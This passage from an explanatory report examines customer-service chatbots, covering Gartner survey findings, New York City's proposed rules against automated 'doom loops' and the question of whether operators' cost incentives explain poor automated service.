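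Other results from the 2026 survey suggest that customers object less to AI than to being unable to reach a person. Gartner reports that half of the respondents find interactions easier when companies use generative AI, while 87% think it essential that such companies also offer a way to reach a human agent. Customers unwilling to deal with AI were most likely to say that being able to switch to a person might change their minds, according to Keller's answers in Insurance-Canada.ca's *Customers Want Access to Human Agents From Companies Using GenAI*. If they meant it, an operator that hides this option may be discouraging people from trying its assistant at all.

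Gartner reported in July that customers trying to resolve a service problem are about three times as likely to use AI tools from other companies as the operator's own chatbot. This finding comes closest to describing what customers do, but it also seems to rest on what they reported about themselves. They may prefer a general assistant because they trust it more, already have it open, or are dealing with a company that has no chatbot. Such a tool can explain Petra's rights to her, but it normally can't see her booking or issue the refund.

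Gartner sells advice to companies that buy these systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though not in a particular product. Polls that vendors of assistants commission are weaker evidence, because the vendor chooses the questions and can choose not to publish results that don't help it sell.

### New York City's proposed rules

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules against "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps responding without dealing with the customer's problem. Sundaram reports that the rules would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating. The definition doesn't depend on whether a system uses AI, so it includes old telephone menus. Brinsa describes the draft's provisions, and the table applies the main ones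 to the invented airline.

| Subject | What the airline would have to do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Make clear to Petra at the start that she is not dealing with a person |
| Quality of help | Avoid repeatedly and unreasonably sending her to menus that don't address her problem, or giving her irrelevant or wrong answers |
| Way out | Offer a single step, such as saying "agent", that puts her in line for a person, and estimate the wait |
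| When no one is free | Offer an alternative, such as a callback request with a stated time for the answer |
| Records | Count, at least once a year, the conversations resolved without a transfer and those with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours |
| Responsibility | Accept that its use of a technology is no defence |

New York City's proposed rules would make it a deceptive trade practice not to disclose that customer service is automated (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). Under the draft, as Brinsa reads it, a company that offers no way to reach a person is presumed to be breaking the rule but can try to prove otherwise. A company whose human agents are busy can choose from seven alternatives, including an email address or a contact form. The right to reach a person is therefore less absolute than some coverage suggested.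 Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*, describes a duty to connect people to a human agent quickly if the chatbot can't help. One member of the public, commenting on the proposal, just wanted to leave a voicemail after shouting at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes.

The provision on responsibility would apply to every law and rule the department enforces, so it reaches well beyond customer service. It would add to the city's rules much the same principle that Rivers applied to Air Canada.

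Fines would start at $525 for a first violation, rise to $1,050 for a second and reach $3,500 for each one after that. A large company could absorb a few of these, so their effect depends on whether the department counts each affected customer as a separate violation. Companies would also owe restitution to customers they harmed, which could cost far more if a faulty assistant had refused thousands of valid refunds.

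The rules were still a proposal on 17 November, when WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their customer-service chatbots and comment before the city finalized the text. The department had scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the start date would depend on how many comments arrived, and promised companies a transition period. The department has a legal reason to write detailed rules, since it can't currently challenge a practice as unconscionable (roughly, grossly unfair) until it completes a lengthy rule-making process. A bill introduced on 12 November would remove that restriction.

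Some of the city's evidence is old. Brinsa notes that the department cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. According to its release from that year, Gartner interviewed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023, before most companies had assistants based on large language models. If the 8% who had used a chatbot came from that sample, they numbered only about 40, and the figure for billing disputes would rest on a few people's answers. It is still plausible that billing disputes are harder to resolve than returns, but 17% is not a reliable estimate for a current assistant.

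### What the rules would catch, and the objections

The proposal would help most when customers realise that the assistant is failing them, as in Colm's double charge, where it keeps talking about a problem it has no rule for. He could type one word and join the queue for someone able to correct the charge. The proposal would do less for Moffatt, who received a single wrong answer, had no reason to doubt it and could already reach an employee by phone. Ines wouldn't ask for a person, because she doesn't know that her case is unclear.

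The yearly counts might reveal some of the rest. A company that reported many resolved conversations and many customers returning within 72 hours would need to explain the discrepancy. But 72 hours is a short window, and in T-Tech's larger trial, much of the new assistant's advantage in repeat contact disappeared between the second day and the fifth. The count of returns also omits customers who give up, and the vendors' billing rules show that companies can define "resolved" very broadly.

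In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) presents the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a set of City Council AI bills separate from the department's proposal. The Chamber objects that broad definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could cover routine customer-service software, and that companies can't estimate their costs while standards remain undefined. The objection about costs has some force against the department's draft, because reasonable people will disagree about when a wait or a repeated menu becomes unreasonable. The objection about definitions has less, since the draft is meant to cover routine customer service and its requirements are modest compared with a licensing system or a safety audit.

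Staffing is the most obvious cost. If the invented airline has 10,000 conversations a day and a visible exit leads an extra 1,000 customers to ask for a person, handling those requests would take about 63 hours of work a day, or roughly nine more people on seven-hour shifts. This assumes 227 seconds per conversation, the time T-Tech's human agents needed when they worked alone. The airline could reduce the extra work by improving the assistant, which is presumably what the city wants. It could also let the queue grow and direct customers to a contact form, which the draft seems to permit if the wait is unreasonably long.

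Few other American rules address the same problem. Sundaram reports that legislators in 37 states have introduced more than 120 bills on chatbots. Several states have passed laws, but these mostly require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human or protect children. In 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced a federal bill that would require call centres to disclose their use of AI and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. Europe has gone further. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that stops large companies from relying on automated customer service alone and entitles customers to a person on request. It gave companies a year to adapt. An EU directive on financial contracts made at a distance, which member states had to apply from June 2026, lets consumers ask for a person before they sign if the firm uses online tools such as chatbots.

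### How much operators' incentives explain

The public cases only partly support the view that assistants serve customers badly because operators want to save money. Air Canada's chatbot offered Moffatt a discount that the airline's policy did not allow and explained how to claim it as a refund, and Cursor's bot drove away paying subscribers. Neither company had any reason to want those answers.

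Incentives better explain what happened around the errors. By February 2023, an Air Canada representative had admitted in writing that the chatbot used "misleading words". The airline still refused the refund, offered a $200 coupon and contested the claim for another year. People made those decisions, which would have been just as unwelcome if the error had been in a printed leaflet. A company that expects to pay a few hundred dollars to the rare customer who goes to a tribunal also has little financial reason to check every answer its chatbot gives.

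Siemiatkowski's remarks about Klarna are stronger evidence, because a chief executive has little to gain by admitting that the company put cost before quality. They also fit the incentive explanation, which predicts that service should change when a company changes its targets. However, Klarna published no comparison of service before and after it recruited more people, so the prediction remains untested there.

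Some of the pressure on customer-service managers comes from their budgets. In a survey of 199 customer-service leaders in April and May 2026, Gartner found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while overall budgets had risen by 2%. If a department with a budget of 100 had been spending 10 on AI, these increases would raise its AI spending to 13.8 and its budget to 102, so spending on everything else would fall from 90 to 88.2. Human agents usually account for much of that other spending. These figures are averages, and some departments may have increased both AI and other spending, but a manager whose budget changed as in this example needs the assistant to reduce human agents' work, whether or not it is ready.

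Operators reply that customers benefit too. An assistant answers at night, doesn't keep anyone on hold and, by Klarna's figures, finishes in a fraction of the time. Cheaper service can also let a company answer questions it would otherwise have left in a queue. Half of the customers in Gartner's survey agree that AI makes things easier. In T-Tech's trial, errors and repeat contact fell as automation rose. The operators' argument is convincing for questions like "where is my card?", where customers just want a quick, correct answer.

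Speed is a weaker argument for an automated assistant when the customer and the company disagree about money. A fast answer doesn't help a customer who is wrongly refused, and the company keeps the money if the customer gives up. An operator that is confident in its assistant would lose little by making the option to reach a human agent easy to see, since most customers who get a satisfactory answer have no reason to use it. If many customers do use it, the operator's automation rate was probably counting unsatisfactory answers as successes.
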